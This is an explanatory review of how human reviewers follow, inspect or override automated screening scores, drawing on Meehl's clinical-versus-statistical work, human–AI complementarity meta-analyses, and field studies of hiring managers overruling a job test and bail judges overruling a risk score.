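# Human review of automated screening decisions: when people follow, inspect or override a model, and what their feedback does to it

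## What reviewers can do with a model's output, and how to tell whether it helps

Screening means sorting many cases into those that go forward and those that do not, usually before anyone examines them in full. Employers screen job applications, lenders screen borrowers, courts screen defendants for release before trial, and hospitals screen scans for signs of cancer. In much of this work, a statistical model now sorts the cases first, and a person called the reviewer makes the final decision and can overrule the model. Researchers have compared human judgement with formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have mostly done as well or better. It is a separate question whether a reviewer who sees the model's output and can overrule it improves the result.

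### Scores, thresholds and defaults

Suppose a letting agency receives a thousand applications for its flats. A model uses the income, rent history and references on each form to produce a score from 0 to 100 that estimates the chance that the applicant will pay the rent for a year. The score alone doesn't propose a decision, so the agency picks a threshold, say 50, and its software marks applications at or above it "accept" and the rest "reject". Each mark is a recommendation, an explicit proposal about what to do.

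The default is what happens if the reviewer does nothing. For example, the software might send out rejection letters at six o'clock unless a clerk stops them. Defaults can also make one kind of reversal harder than the other. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers see a risk score from 1 to 20. When a child's predicted risk of removal from the home scores 18 or more, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline to send an investigator.

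A reviewer can follow the model's recommendation, or override it by reversing the proposed decision. Before doing either, the reviewer can inspect the case by looking at evidence beyond the model's output. For example, a clerk might ring an applicant's last landlord or read the covering letter. The final decision doesn't show whether the reviewer inspected the case, so a clerk who checks forty files and agrees with the model on all of them produces the same record as one who clicks "accept" forty times without checking.

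The best reason to override is private information, meaning facts that the reviewer has and the model does not. For example, an applicant's last landlord may tell the reviewer that the missed payments on file came from a bank's mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) formalize this in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, where the model uses characteristics X and the reviewer may know other facts, U. The best possible decision depends on the expected outcome given both X and U, but the model alone can use only X. The model's designer controls the decision only through the recommendation, so a good design has to account for when reviewers will follow it.

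If the agency keeps a record of the clerk's decisions, corrections or reasons and uses it to change the model, that record is feedback. We will first consider whether the overrides themselves help, and later how feedback affects a model that learns from it.

### When overrides raise accuracy

For a yes/no decision in which both kinds of mistake cost the same, the test takes one line. Suppose the model errs in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer reverses a share *c* of its errors and a share *w* of its correct outputs. With only two options, reversing an error always produces a right decision, and reversing a correct output always produces a wrong one. Accuracy starts at 1 − *e*, gains *e·c* and loses (1 − *e*)·*w*. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only when

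*e·c* > (1 − *e*)·*w*

Now let the agency's model make 100 errors in its 1,000 cases, and give the same files to two clerks.

| | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors reversed (of 100) | 40 | 70 |
| Correct outputs reversed (of 900) | 45 | 15 |
| Override rate | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Accuracy without overrides | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy with overrides | 89.5% | 95.5% |

The two clerks have the same override rate, which is the share of recommendations that a reviewer reverses. An organisation that monitors only this rate cannot tell that Clerk A makes the results worse while Clerk B removes more than half of the errors. An override is corrective if the model was wrong, which was true of 47% of Clerk A's overrides and 82% of Clerk B's. In a yes/no decision where both kinds of error are equally serious, overrides improve the results only if more than half of them are corrective.

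This condition is harder to meet when the model is more accurate, because it requires *c/w* to exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*. If the model errs in 10% of cases, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to reverse an error as to reverse a correct output. Clerk A, at eight times, falls just short. If the model errs in 2% of cases, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely. But if Clerk A reviews a model that errs in 20% of cases, with the same *c* and *w*, accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. A reviewer who improves accuracy can therefore start to reduce it when the agency buys a better model, even if the reviewer's skill hasn't changed.

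When some errors cost more than others, the test of a reviewer is the total cost of the errors rather than their number. Suppose that turning away a good tenant costs the agency one unit and accepting a tenant who stops paying costs five. The model's 100 errors consist of 30 wrongful acceptances and 70 wrongful rejections. Clerk B reverses all 70 wrongful rejections, which saves 70 units, but lets in 15 applicants whom the model had rightly marked for rejection, which costs 75. Accuracy rises to 95.5%, but the agency loses 5 units overall. Clerk A corrects all 30 wrongful acceptances and 10 of the wrongful rejections, which saves 160 units, but turns away 45 good tenants, which costs 45, so the agency gains 115 units even though accuracy falls.

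The same costs determine where the threshold should be. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring example, a firm should hire when the probability that the applicant is good reaches the cost of a bad hire divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of missing a good one. For the letting agency, this gives a threshold of 5/6, or about 83 on its scale, whereas equal costs would give 50. The clerk should therefore reverse a rejection only when more than five-sixths sure that the applicant will pay, but should reverse an acceptance when the chance that the applicant won't pay seems greater than one-sixth.

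All of this requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and in screening that is usually possible only for the applicants who were accepted. The agency finds out whether its tenants pay their rent, but never whether the people it rejected would have paid. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are observed only for cases decided one way. The agency can eventually check a clerk's decision to reverse a rejection, because the tenant moves in, but it can't check a decision to reverse an acceptance, because the applicant is turned away. Without those missing outcomes, neither *c* nor *w* can be computed unless the agency uses an additional method, such as those in the research on bail judges.

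### Meehl and the broken leg

The accuracy condition is essentially an old argument of the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book gathered about twenty studies comparing "clinical" prediction, made by expert judgment, with "statistical" prediction, made by a formula or table. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, retell the early cases and add a tally of far more studies. In one study from 1943, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades from test scores, school records, personality inventories, an eight-page form and an interview. Their predictions were compared with those of an equation that used two variables, an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors were as accurate as the equation for women and less accurate for men.

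Grove and Meehl's larger count covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, from diagnosis to parole violation and bankruptcy. They counted a study in favour of the formula or the experts only if the gap in accuracy was big enough to matter, roughly the difference between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In most studies the experts had all the formula's data plus more, and they never had less. Their years of training and experience made almost no difference to the results.

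Meehl himself supplied the best case for overriding a formula. In his example, a formula gives a professor a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast. Nobody who knew this would stick with the formula. The "broken leg" has since become the standard example of private information, and experts who dislike formulas often appeal to it.

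Grove and Meehl reply that expert and formula are equally accurate where they agree, so any difference between them must come from the cases where they disagree. If the experts were right in most of those cases, they would be more accurate overall. They are not, so their departures from the formula cannot usually be right. A broken leg is an unusual fact because anyone can verify it and its effect on cinema-going is nearly certain, neither of which is true of a parole board's hunch about a prisoner's new attitude.

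The argument holds on average but is less useful for judging a single override. In the 64 tied studies, the expert and the formula must have been right about equally often when they disagreed, so siding with the expert would have made little difference to overall accuracy. The totals also combine two reasons why experts differ from a formula. Sometimes they have noticed something special, and sometimes they have weighed the ordinary facts inconsistently. Grove and Meehl concede that bad overrides of the second kind could be hiding the benefit of good overrides of the first kind, in which case forbidding all overrides would make matters worse. They advised overriding rarely, on clear-cut facts. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two kinds.

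Meehl's old result is also limited in scope. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that it concerns problems with a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, where researchers judge the predictions only on average. Most screening fits that description. But the more a reviewer relies on evidence the organisation hasn't recorded, the less we can infer from Meehl's count about whether the reviewer or the model will predict better.

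### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Reviewers can fail the accuracy condition by reversing too few of the model's errors, which keeps *c* low, or too many of its correct outputs, which raises *w*.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a model's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. It produces errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the software passes an application with a crudely forged payslip, and the clerk never opens the attachment. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence. For example, the software proposes rejection because of an unpaid debt, and the clerk rejects the application even though the file contains a receipt showing the debt was paid.

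The idea comes from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had volunteers fly a simulator, some with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and counted each group's mistakes. The volunteers were 80 students, half of whom had the aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Those who flew on instruments alone outperformed those with a very, but not perfectly, reliable aid. A report from the same line of work, *Automation*, adds that people with the aid did modestly better on events where it did not fail. So the aid hurt performance when it failed, and whether such an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails and how serious each failure is. Results from students in a basic simulator are weak evidence about pilots, and weaker still about loan officers.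 But health professionals show a similar pattern. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 of them in which correct advice helped greatly and wrong advice pushed accuracy well below its level without advice.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting a model's output even though it is more accurate than one's own judgement, often after seeing the model err. For example, a clerk might see one recommended tenant default in the first month and rely on instinct from then on. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) popularised the term in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five experiments with some 2,400 participants in all. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real past students had done, using eight facts about each. A statistical model used the same facts. Beforehand,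 some participants watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten further cases.

The model predicted the students' results more accurately than the participants did: its forecasts correlated with the results at 0.53, against 0.16 for theirs. In a second task, ranking American states by airline passengers, people made nearly twice as much error as the model. Yet participants who had seen the model perform chose it less often than those who had not. Across the five studies, those who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it in every study that tested this, while seeing the human's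 larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one of four studies.

These experiments measure something narrower than overriding, because participants chose one method for all the upcoming cases and could not accept the model's forecast in some and reverse it in others. Only a few dollars depended on the choice. In one of the two airline studies, the effect was not statistically significant among participants who had seen the model outperform the human, although it was in the larger replication. People also don't seem to start out averse to models. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The two findings are compatible, because the participants of Dietvorst and colleagues who had not yet seen the model perform also trusted it more than the human. Trust seems to start high and fall once people see the model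 make mistakes.

Whether reviewers in screening trust a model too much or too little may depend on the kind of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on automation bias has mostly studied diagnostic tasks, such as reading instruments or scans, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Research on aversion has mostly studied forecasts of what people will do, where every predictor errs often and visibly. On that reasoning, a radiologist is more likely to show automation bias, and a bail judge is more likely to show aversion. Time pressure and complex tasks make people more likely to follow the model in both settings.

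### Whether person and model together beat the better of the two

A reviewer who satisfies the accuracy condition makes the pair better than the model alone. Complementarity is a stricter standard, which requires the person and model together to do better than either would alone. The largest body of evidence on it comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two combined. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances in standard deviations.

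People and a model together did clearly better than people alone (*g* = +0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison gave −0.27 for decisions among fixed options, the kind that screening involves. It gave +0.19 for open-ended creation tasks, but that estimate was based on only 34 effect sizes and did not differ significantly from zero.

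The average hides a split that matters more. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46). Where the AI alone outperformed people, adding the person dragged it down (−0.54). Two tasks from a single experimental design, with an equally accurate AI in each, show the mechanism:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
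| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People's departures from the AI's answers lowered overall accuracy by four percentage points on the hotel reviews and raised it by seventeen on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. This is a hypothesis, but a natural one, since the knowledge that lets someone classify a bird would also help them notice the AI's mistakes. The implication for screening is awkward, because organisations tend to bring in a model where they believe it predicts better than their staff, and the experiments found losses where the AI was better than people.

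There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the loss. The experiments varied enormously, and much of the variation remains unexplained. The comparison with "the better of the two" also relies on hindsight, because an organisation must often choose before it knows which is better. The result also shifted over time, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction.

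The later update gives no sign that this was the start of an upward trend. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search, read and code the literature on generative AI, and by 26 October 2026 the agents had drawn 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The estimate of that shortfall comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The update leaves out simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis remains the closer evidence for credit or bail scores, while the update is relevant to language models that rank or summarise.

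People and a model can make better decisions together than either makes alone. In an online hiring experiment, McLaughlin and Spiess gave participants 25 decisions each and varied how the algorithm chose its recommendations. The most effective algorithm was designed to help where people were unsure, on the assumption that they would heed it only in those cases. People using it outperformed both unassisted people and the best algorithm alone. Judgments can also be pooled without anyone reviewing anyone else's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports gains from combining doctors' diagnoses with those of five AI models over more than 2,100 case descriptions. The gains held particularly for open-ended questions, and less for the simple yes/no decisions that fill a screening queue.

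One reason reviewers do so poorly in experiments may be that they rarely learn the right answers. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. In those conditions, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (+0.12). In the other conditions they did slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its output: +0.30 when participants learned the answers and −0.31 when they did not. No study had experimentally varied only whether participants learned the answers, so the link may reflect something else about the ten papers. If learning the answers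 does help, reviewers in screening are poorly placed to benefit. The letting agency's clerk waits up to a year to learn whether an accepted tenant was a good choice, and never learns whether a rejected one would have been.

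## Hiring managers who overrule a job test

Most of the experiments described so far gave volunteers low-stakes decisions. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied real hiring at 15 firms that adopted a job test but let managers overrule it. They asked whether managers who overruled the test more often hired better workers.

### The test and how long workers stayed

All 15 firms bought the test from the same provider to fill the same kind of low-skilled service job. Hoffman and colleagues could not name the job, but they liken it to data entry, call-centre work or grading standardised tests. Each worker does essentially one task and works alone. Applicants spend 30 to 60 minutes on an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour in work situations. The provider's algorithm, built from earlier workers' answers and later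 performance, then grades the applicants' answers. About 48% of applicants were graded green for high potential, 32% yellow for moderate potential and 20% red for the lowest potential.

The grade is a coarse score, but in practice it serves as a recommendation to hire greens before yellows and yellows before reds. The firms encouraged managers to consider it, and some had policies against hiring low scorers, but managers still had wide freedom to choose someone other than the recommended applicant.

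The main measure of a good hire was tenure, the time a worker stayed in the job. Turnover was expensive for these firms because they paid new workers through weeks of training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days. Among workers who were hired after the test was introduced and had since left, greens stayed 122 days on average, yellows 110 and reds 92. The gaps may be wider among all applicants, since managers may have hired only the yellows and reds who impressed them in some other way.

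The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times over several years. Hoffman and colleagues could therefore estimate its effect by comparing the change in tenure at each location that adopted the test with the change over the same months at locations whose testing status stayed the same. This comparison separates the effect of the test from changes that affect every location, such as a recession that leaves workers with fewer other jobs. They had records of about 266,000 hires, a third of them made after the location began testing.

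In the first version of their paper, from 2015, Hoffman and colleagues found that the test lengthened tenure by about 15%, counting only jobs that had already ended. In their 2017 revision, the same measure gave about 14%, but the estimate rose to just over 25% when they also accounted for the 21% of workers who were still employed when the data ended. The share of workers who stayed a full year rose by 7.5 percentage points.

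These estimates would be too high if firms had introduced the test first at locations where tenure was about to improve anyway. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this. Before the test, tenure at the locations that adopted it early was neither longer nor on a better trend than elsewhere. But the firms had chosen to buy the test, presumably because they expected it to help, and less enthusiastic firms might gain less.

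As in the experiments, then, people with a model did better than people alone, which leaves open whether their overrides helped.

### Counting exceptions

An exception, in the paper's terms, occurs when a manager hires a lower-graded applicant while a higher-graded one goes unhired. Hoffman and colleagues count exceptions within a pool, meaning the applicants whom one manager is considering at one location in one month. A hire counts once for every better-graded applicant left behind, so choosing a single yellow ahead of a hundred greens produces a hundred exceptions. The formula is:

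exception rate = [yellows hired × greens unhired + reds hired × (greens unhired + yellows unhired)] ÷ maximum possible exceptions

The maximum is the number of exceptions the manager would make by filling the same number of jobs from the bottom up, reds first and then yellows. Dividing the actual number of exceptions by this maximum makes different applicant pools comparable. For example, a manager with only red applicants cannot make any exceptions, however biased the manager is.

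Suppose a pool has three greens, two yellows and one red, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The yellow was chosen over two unhired greens, which makes two exceptions. The worst possible choice for two jobs would be the red and a yellow. The red would then rank ahead of three greens and the other yellow, and the hired yellow ahead of three greens, which makes seven. The exception rate is therefore 2/7, or about 0.29. The other choices compare as follows:

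| Hired | Exceptions | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two greens | 0 | 0 |
| One green, one yellow | 2 | 0.29 |
| One green, one red | 4 | 0.57 |
| Two yellows | 6 | 0.86 |
| One yellow, one red | 7 | 1 |

A manager who hired two people at random from this pool would have an average exception rate of 42%. The real pools were much larger, averaging 260 applicants, and their average exception rate was 22%. Most managers paid some attention to the grades, since 86% of workers came from pools with fewer exceptions than random hiring would have produced.

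### Why frequent exceptions can reveal mistakes

A manager may make many exceptions to the test because they know a lot about applicants beyond their grades, or because they favour people with the same hobbies. The exception rates may be the same in both cases, but the better-informed manager's hires should stay longer.

Hoffman and colleagues turn this idea into a model in which a manager's payoff from hiring an applicant is

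*U* = (1 − *k*)·*a* + *k*·*b*

Here *a* is the applicant's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that draws the manager to the applicant, and *k* is the weight the manager gives to *b*. The manager knows *b* but sees only a noisy signal of *a*, such as an impression from an interview. The more precise the signal, the better the manager's private information.

It follows that managers make more exceptions when their private information is better and when *k* is higher. The quality of their hires falls as *k* rises, but when *k* = 0 it improves with better information.

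Suppose Anna makes more exceptions than Ben and her hires are worse. If her *k* were zero, her extra exceptions could come only from better information, and her hires would be better than Ben's. Since they are worse, her *k* must be above zero. She may still know useful things that the test misses, but that can't fully explain her exceptions.

A positive *k* can reflect prejudice, overconfidence in one's own interviews, or incentives that differ from the firm's. A manager at the test provider told Hoffman and colleagues that recruiters always have targets for filling vacancies and often for short-term tenure. Someone who must fill twenty posts by the first of March might reasonably take a yellow applicant who can start at once. The data did not include applicants' race, sex or age, so the study could not separate favouritism from honest error.

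### What happened to the managers' hires

After the test was introduced, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location, adjusting for the month of hire, the type of position, local unemployment and trends at each location. They also adjusted for the number of applicants in the pool, the share hired and the shares graded green and yellow. They averaged each manager's exception rate over all the pools the manager hired from, 18 on average, so that one unusual month would have little effect.

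Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. After all these adjustments, an exception rate one standard deviation (roughly ten percentage points) higher was associated with about 6% shorter tenure. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from almost no effect to about 11%. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an early version of the study, gives 5%.

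A second comparison also used the locations' records from before the test. At locations with an average exception rate, the test lengthened tenure by about 25%. The gain was smaller where managers hired against the test more often. It was about 10% at locations with an exception rate one standard deviation above the average, and about 45% at those one standard deviation below it.

The result depends somewhat on how exceptions are counted. Hoffman and colleagues also tried a simpler score that gives two points for each green applicant hired and one for each yellow, and gives less weight to how many better applicants were left over. On this score, managers who hired against the test still had hires who stayed for less time, but the link was statistically significant in only one of four versions of the analysis.

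### Other explanations for the shorter stays

Hoffman and colleagues checked whether managers might be knowingly accepting shorter tenure to get more productive workers. They used output per hour, such as calls handled or tests graded, which six of the firms recorded for about a quarter of all hires. Workers hired by managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher completed 0.11 fewer tasks per hour, a difference of 2.3% of a standard deviation and not significantly different from zero. The estimate is precise enough to rule out any sizeable gain in speed, but it doesn't cover other qualities a manager might value, such as accuracy or reliability. Grades on the job test also had little relation to output per hour, so the evidence against exceptions is almost entirely about tenure.

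A harder problem is that the data include who was hired but not who received an offer. If every green turns down the job and the manager then hires a yellow, that still counts as an exception under the formula. This could produce the main result without any bad judgement by managers, because greens are more likely to refuse where other jobs are plentiful, and workers there are also more likely to quit. The adjustments for location and unemployment deal with part of this. Hoffman and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many greens as jobs, which supplied 84% of hires, and the result held. That makes it less likely that managers had run out of greens, but some managers may be slower to make offers and lose more of their best applicants. Their hires would look like overrides even if they had tried to follow the test.

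A manager might also be right to hire a yellow if the greens in that pool were unusually weak. To test this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over in one month but who were hired later. If managers were right to make these exceptions, the yellows hired first should have stayed longer than the greens they passed over. Instead, the greens stayed about 4% longer than yellows from the same pool, although this gap could be due to chance. The evidence on reds was clearer. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. The early version that NBER summarised reported larger gaps of 8%, 24% and 17% respectively.

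This is the study's most direct evidence on the exceptions, because it compares people whom the same manager was considering at the same time. But it covers only passed-over applicants who were eventually hired. Those still willing to start a month or more later may have stayed longer because they wanted the job more than most. Hoffman and colleagues found that workers who started after longer delays were no better, which makes this less of a concern. The problem of selective labels remains, however, for the many rejected applicants who never joined.

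### What a comparison of managers leaves open

The main result compares managers and gives little evidence about any single override. Grove and Meehl conceded that bad overrides can hide the benefit of good ones. Some managers may also have overruled the test often and hired well. Hoffman says in *The Hiring Revolution*, an Analysis Group interview, that the pattern "was not uniform across all managers". A firm that disciplined every manager with a high override rate could therefore punish some of its best judges of applicants. Later research on bail measured the quality of each judge's overrides.

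The result also doesn't show that firms should forbid exceptions. Every manager in the study had some freedom to overrule the test, so there was no group that hired strictly by grade. Suppose that each manager's first ten exceptions rest on solid private information and any beyond that are mistakes. Managers who make thirty exceptions would then hire worse people than those who make ten, but so would managers who were allowed none. In 2015, Hoffman and colleagues wrote that firms could improve their hires by limiting managers' discretion. In the published abstract, they conclude more cautiously that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, "not only because they have superior private information".

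Estrada (2019), in *Rules versus Discretion in Public Service*, compared teachers hired by Mexican schools through a standardised exam with those chosen at the teachers' union's discretion. The union's choices did considerably worse at raising pupils' achievement. That supports the case for rules, but the union chose teachers by a separate route and wasn't overruling exam results.

A firm can also limit exceptions without banning them. Frankel (2021), in *Selecting Applicants*, worked out what a firm should allow when a manager has both useful information and biases. In some cases, the best rule lets the manager hire any group whose average test score is high enough. If a green applicant counts for two points, a yellow for one and a red for none, a required average of 1.5 would let the manager hire at most one yellow for every green. The manager would have to save exceptions for the applicants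 who seemed to deserve them most.

It is uncertain how far the findings apply to other jobs and screening tools. The test was a questionnaire that gave applicants one of three grades, very different from the language models that now rank résumés, and the work was simple and solitary. Hoffman and colleagues expect managers' private information to be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks. They also note that these managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so a manager who put too much faith in a good interview had little chance to discover the mistake.

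## Bail judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared bail judges in one American city with an algorithm. For each judge, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and 10% did better. The published article gives the same shares as the 2023 working paper, which has more detailed figures. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with one another, so they could not tell whether any manager chose better than the test alone would have.

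### The judges and the risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, set bail (money that the defendant must pay or guarantee to leave jail), or refuse release. Under the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges should release most people, because no court has yet found them guilty, and should consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime.

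The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge receives a file with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. It recommends detaining anyone with the highest score for a new arrest, which is about 16% of cases, and releasing everyone else, with or without check-ins.

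The file also contains the judge's private information, meaning facts that the judge can see but the algorithm ignores. These include the defendant's address, the details of the charges and any warning from a court officer that the person may threaten a victim. Judges generally decide from the file, before a video hearing that lasts less than five minutes, so the researchers could read most of what the judges knew.

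Judges reversed 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, for an overall override rate of 18%. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often, each kind of override occurred in roughly one case in ten. But judges paid attention to the recommendation. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

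### Separating skill from leniency

A judge may overrule the algorithm because they think it ranked the defendants wrongly, or because they accept the ranking but are willing to release more defendants. Only a disagreement about the ranking tests whether the judge predicts better than the algorithm.

Comparing judges by the misconduct rates of the defendants they release confuses leniency with skill, because a judge who releases more people usually has to release riskier ones. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 60% of defendants, they ask what the misconduct rate would have been if the court had released the 60% with the lowest risk scores.

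Suppose three judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The algorithm recommends releasing the 800 with the lowest scores, of whom 15% would commit misconduct. Releasing only the 600 with the lowest scores would lower the rate to 10%, and releasing 900 would raise it to 20%.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants released | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| Released defendants who commit misconduct | 90 | 180 | 162 |
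| Judge's misconduct rate | 15% | 20% | 18% |
| Algorithm's rate at the same release rate | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Difference in percentage points | +5 | 0 | −2 |

Judge A has the lowest misconduct rate of the three but is the worst at predicting. If the court had released the safest 600 people instead, it would have had 60 cases of misconduct rather than 90. Judge B has the highest misconduct rate, but only because B is more lenient than the algorithm's designers. The algorithm would have done no better at that release rate. Judge C is just as lenient as B and predicts better than the algorithm.

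The difference in the bottom row measures all of a judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking together, so we can't use it to determine whether any particular override corrected a mistake.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Because of selective labels, outcomes are missing for people whom the judge detained but the algorithm would have released. These people might not have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that the score didn't reflect. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could range from zero, if every detained defendant would have committed misconduct, to as many as 98%, if every one would have behaved well.

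Angelova and colleagues narrow this range by using the way the court assigns cases. Judges work rotating shifts, so people arrested at about the same time are assigned to judges almost at random. After adjustment for time and shift, each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants.

If one judge released every defendant whose score fell below some cutoff, that judge's misconduct rate for those defendants would be the average for the whole low-scoring group. Since the assignment of defendants to judges is close to random, the same average would apply to other judges' low-scoring defendants, including the defendants they jailed.

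Where no judge releases everyone, the researchers extrapolate. They plot each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those released, fit a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. For example, if judges who release 80% of the group see a misconduct rate of 12%, and those who release 90% see a rate of 13%, the line reaches 14% at full release. In the real data, the line reached 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

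They repeat this at many cutoffs to estimate what the misconduct rate would be under the algorithm at each judge's release rate, then subtract that estimate from the judge's actual misconduct rate. They also adjust for chance, because a judge with few cases can look very good or very bad through luck.

### How many judges beat the algorithm

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under the judges than it would have been if the algorithm had released defendants at the same rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the true share is probably at least three-quarters.

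Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. About 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these rates imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct. Taken literally, the judges detained people who were safer than those they released, but the gap between 15.9% and 14.7% is small enough to be due to chance.

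Angelova and colleagues point out that the city could therefore lower its misconduct rate by releasing everyone. But total misconduct would rise from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would be free to commit it.

Luck doesn't seem to explain most of the differences between judges. The researchers used the first half of each judge's cases to predict performance in the second half. A judge predicted to do one percentage point worse than the algorithm did 0.69 points worse on average. Even so, the estimates are too imprecise to grade individual judges reliably, so the city could not use them to identify which tenth of the 62 judges, about six people, to trust.

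When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's points system with a more accurate machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

### What the better judges do differently

To learn what makes some judges better, the researchers split them into high-skill and low-skill groups. A judge counts as high-skill if the estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm is below 90%, so some high-skill judges are still more likely than not to be worse than the algorithm. Overall, the misconduct rate under high-skill judges was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and under low-skill judges it was 3.5 points above.

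The two groups of judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, whereas the hiring managers who made more exceptions tended to make worse hires. Experience, political party and a past career as a prosecutor didn't predict judges' skill either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the study tested so many characteristics that one such result could easily be a coincidence.

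Private information seems to matter more. Angelova and colleagues built one model to imitate the high-skill judges and another to imitate the low-skill judges, using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models would have led to nearly the same misconduct rate, which suggests that both groups use those facts in much the same way. But the high-skill judges did better than their model and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so the difference between the groups must come mostly from how they respond to anything beyond those facts.

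Case files show some of the differences between high-skill and low-skill judges. Low-skill judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more willing to release people with a violent charge against an adult or a warning from a court officer, both of which do predict it. But these recorded facts explain only a small part of the 3.5 points by which low-skill judges fell short of the algorithm. A model that includes them accounts for 1.0 of those points, compared with 0.7 without them, so what the best judges notice is still largely unknown.

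The groups also set different terms of release. Low-skill judges required money bail more often, by about 10 percentage points among defendants with similar scores. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. This complicates the claim that high-skill judges are better at predicting. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, these judges may do well partly because they set better conditions.

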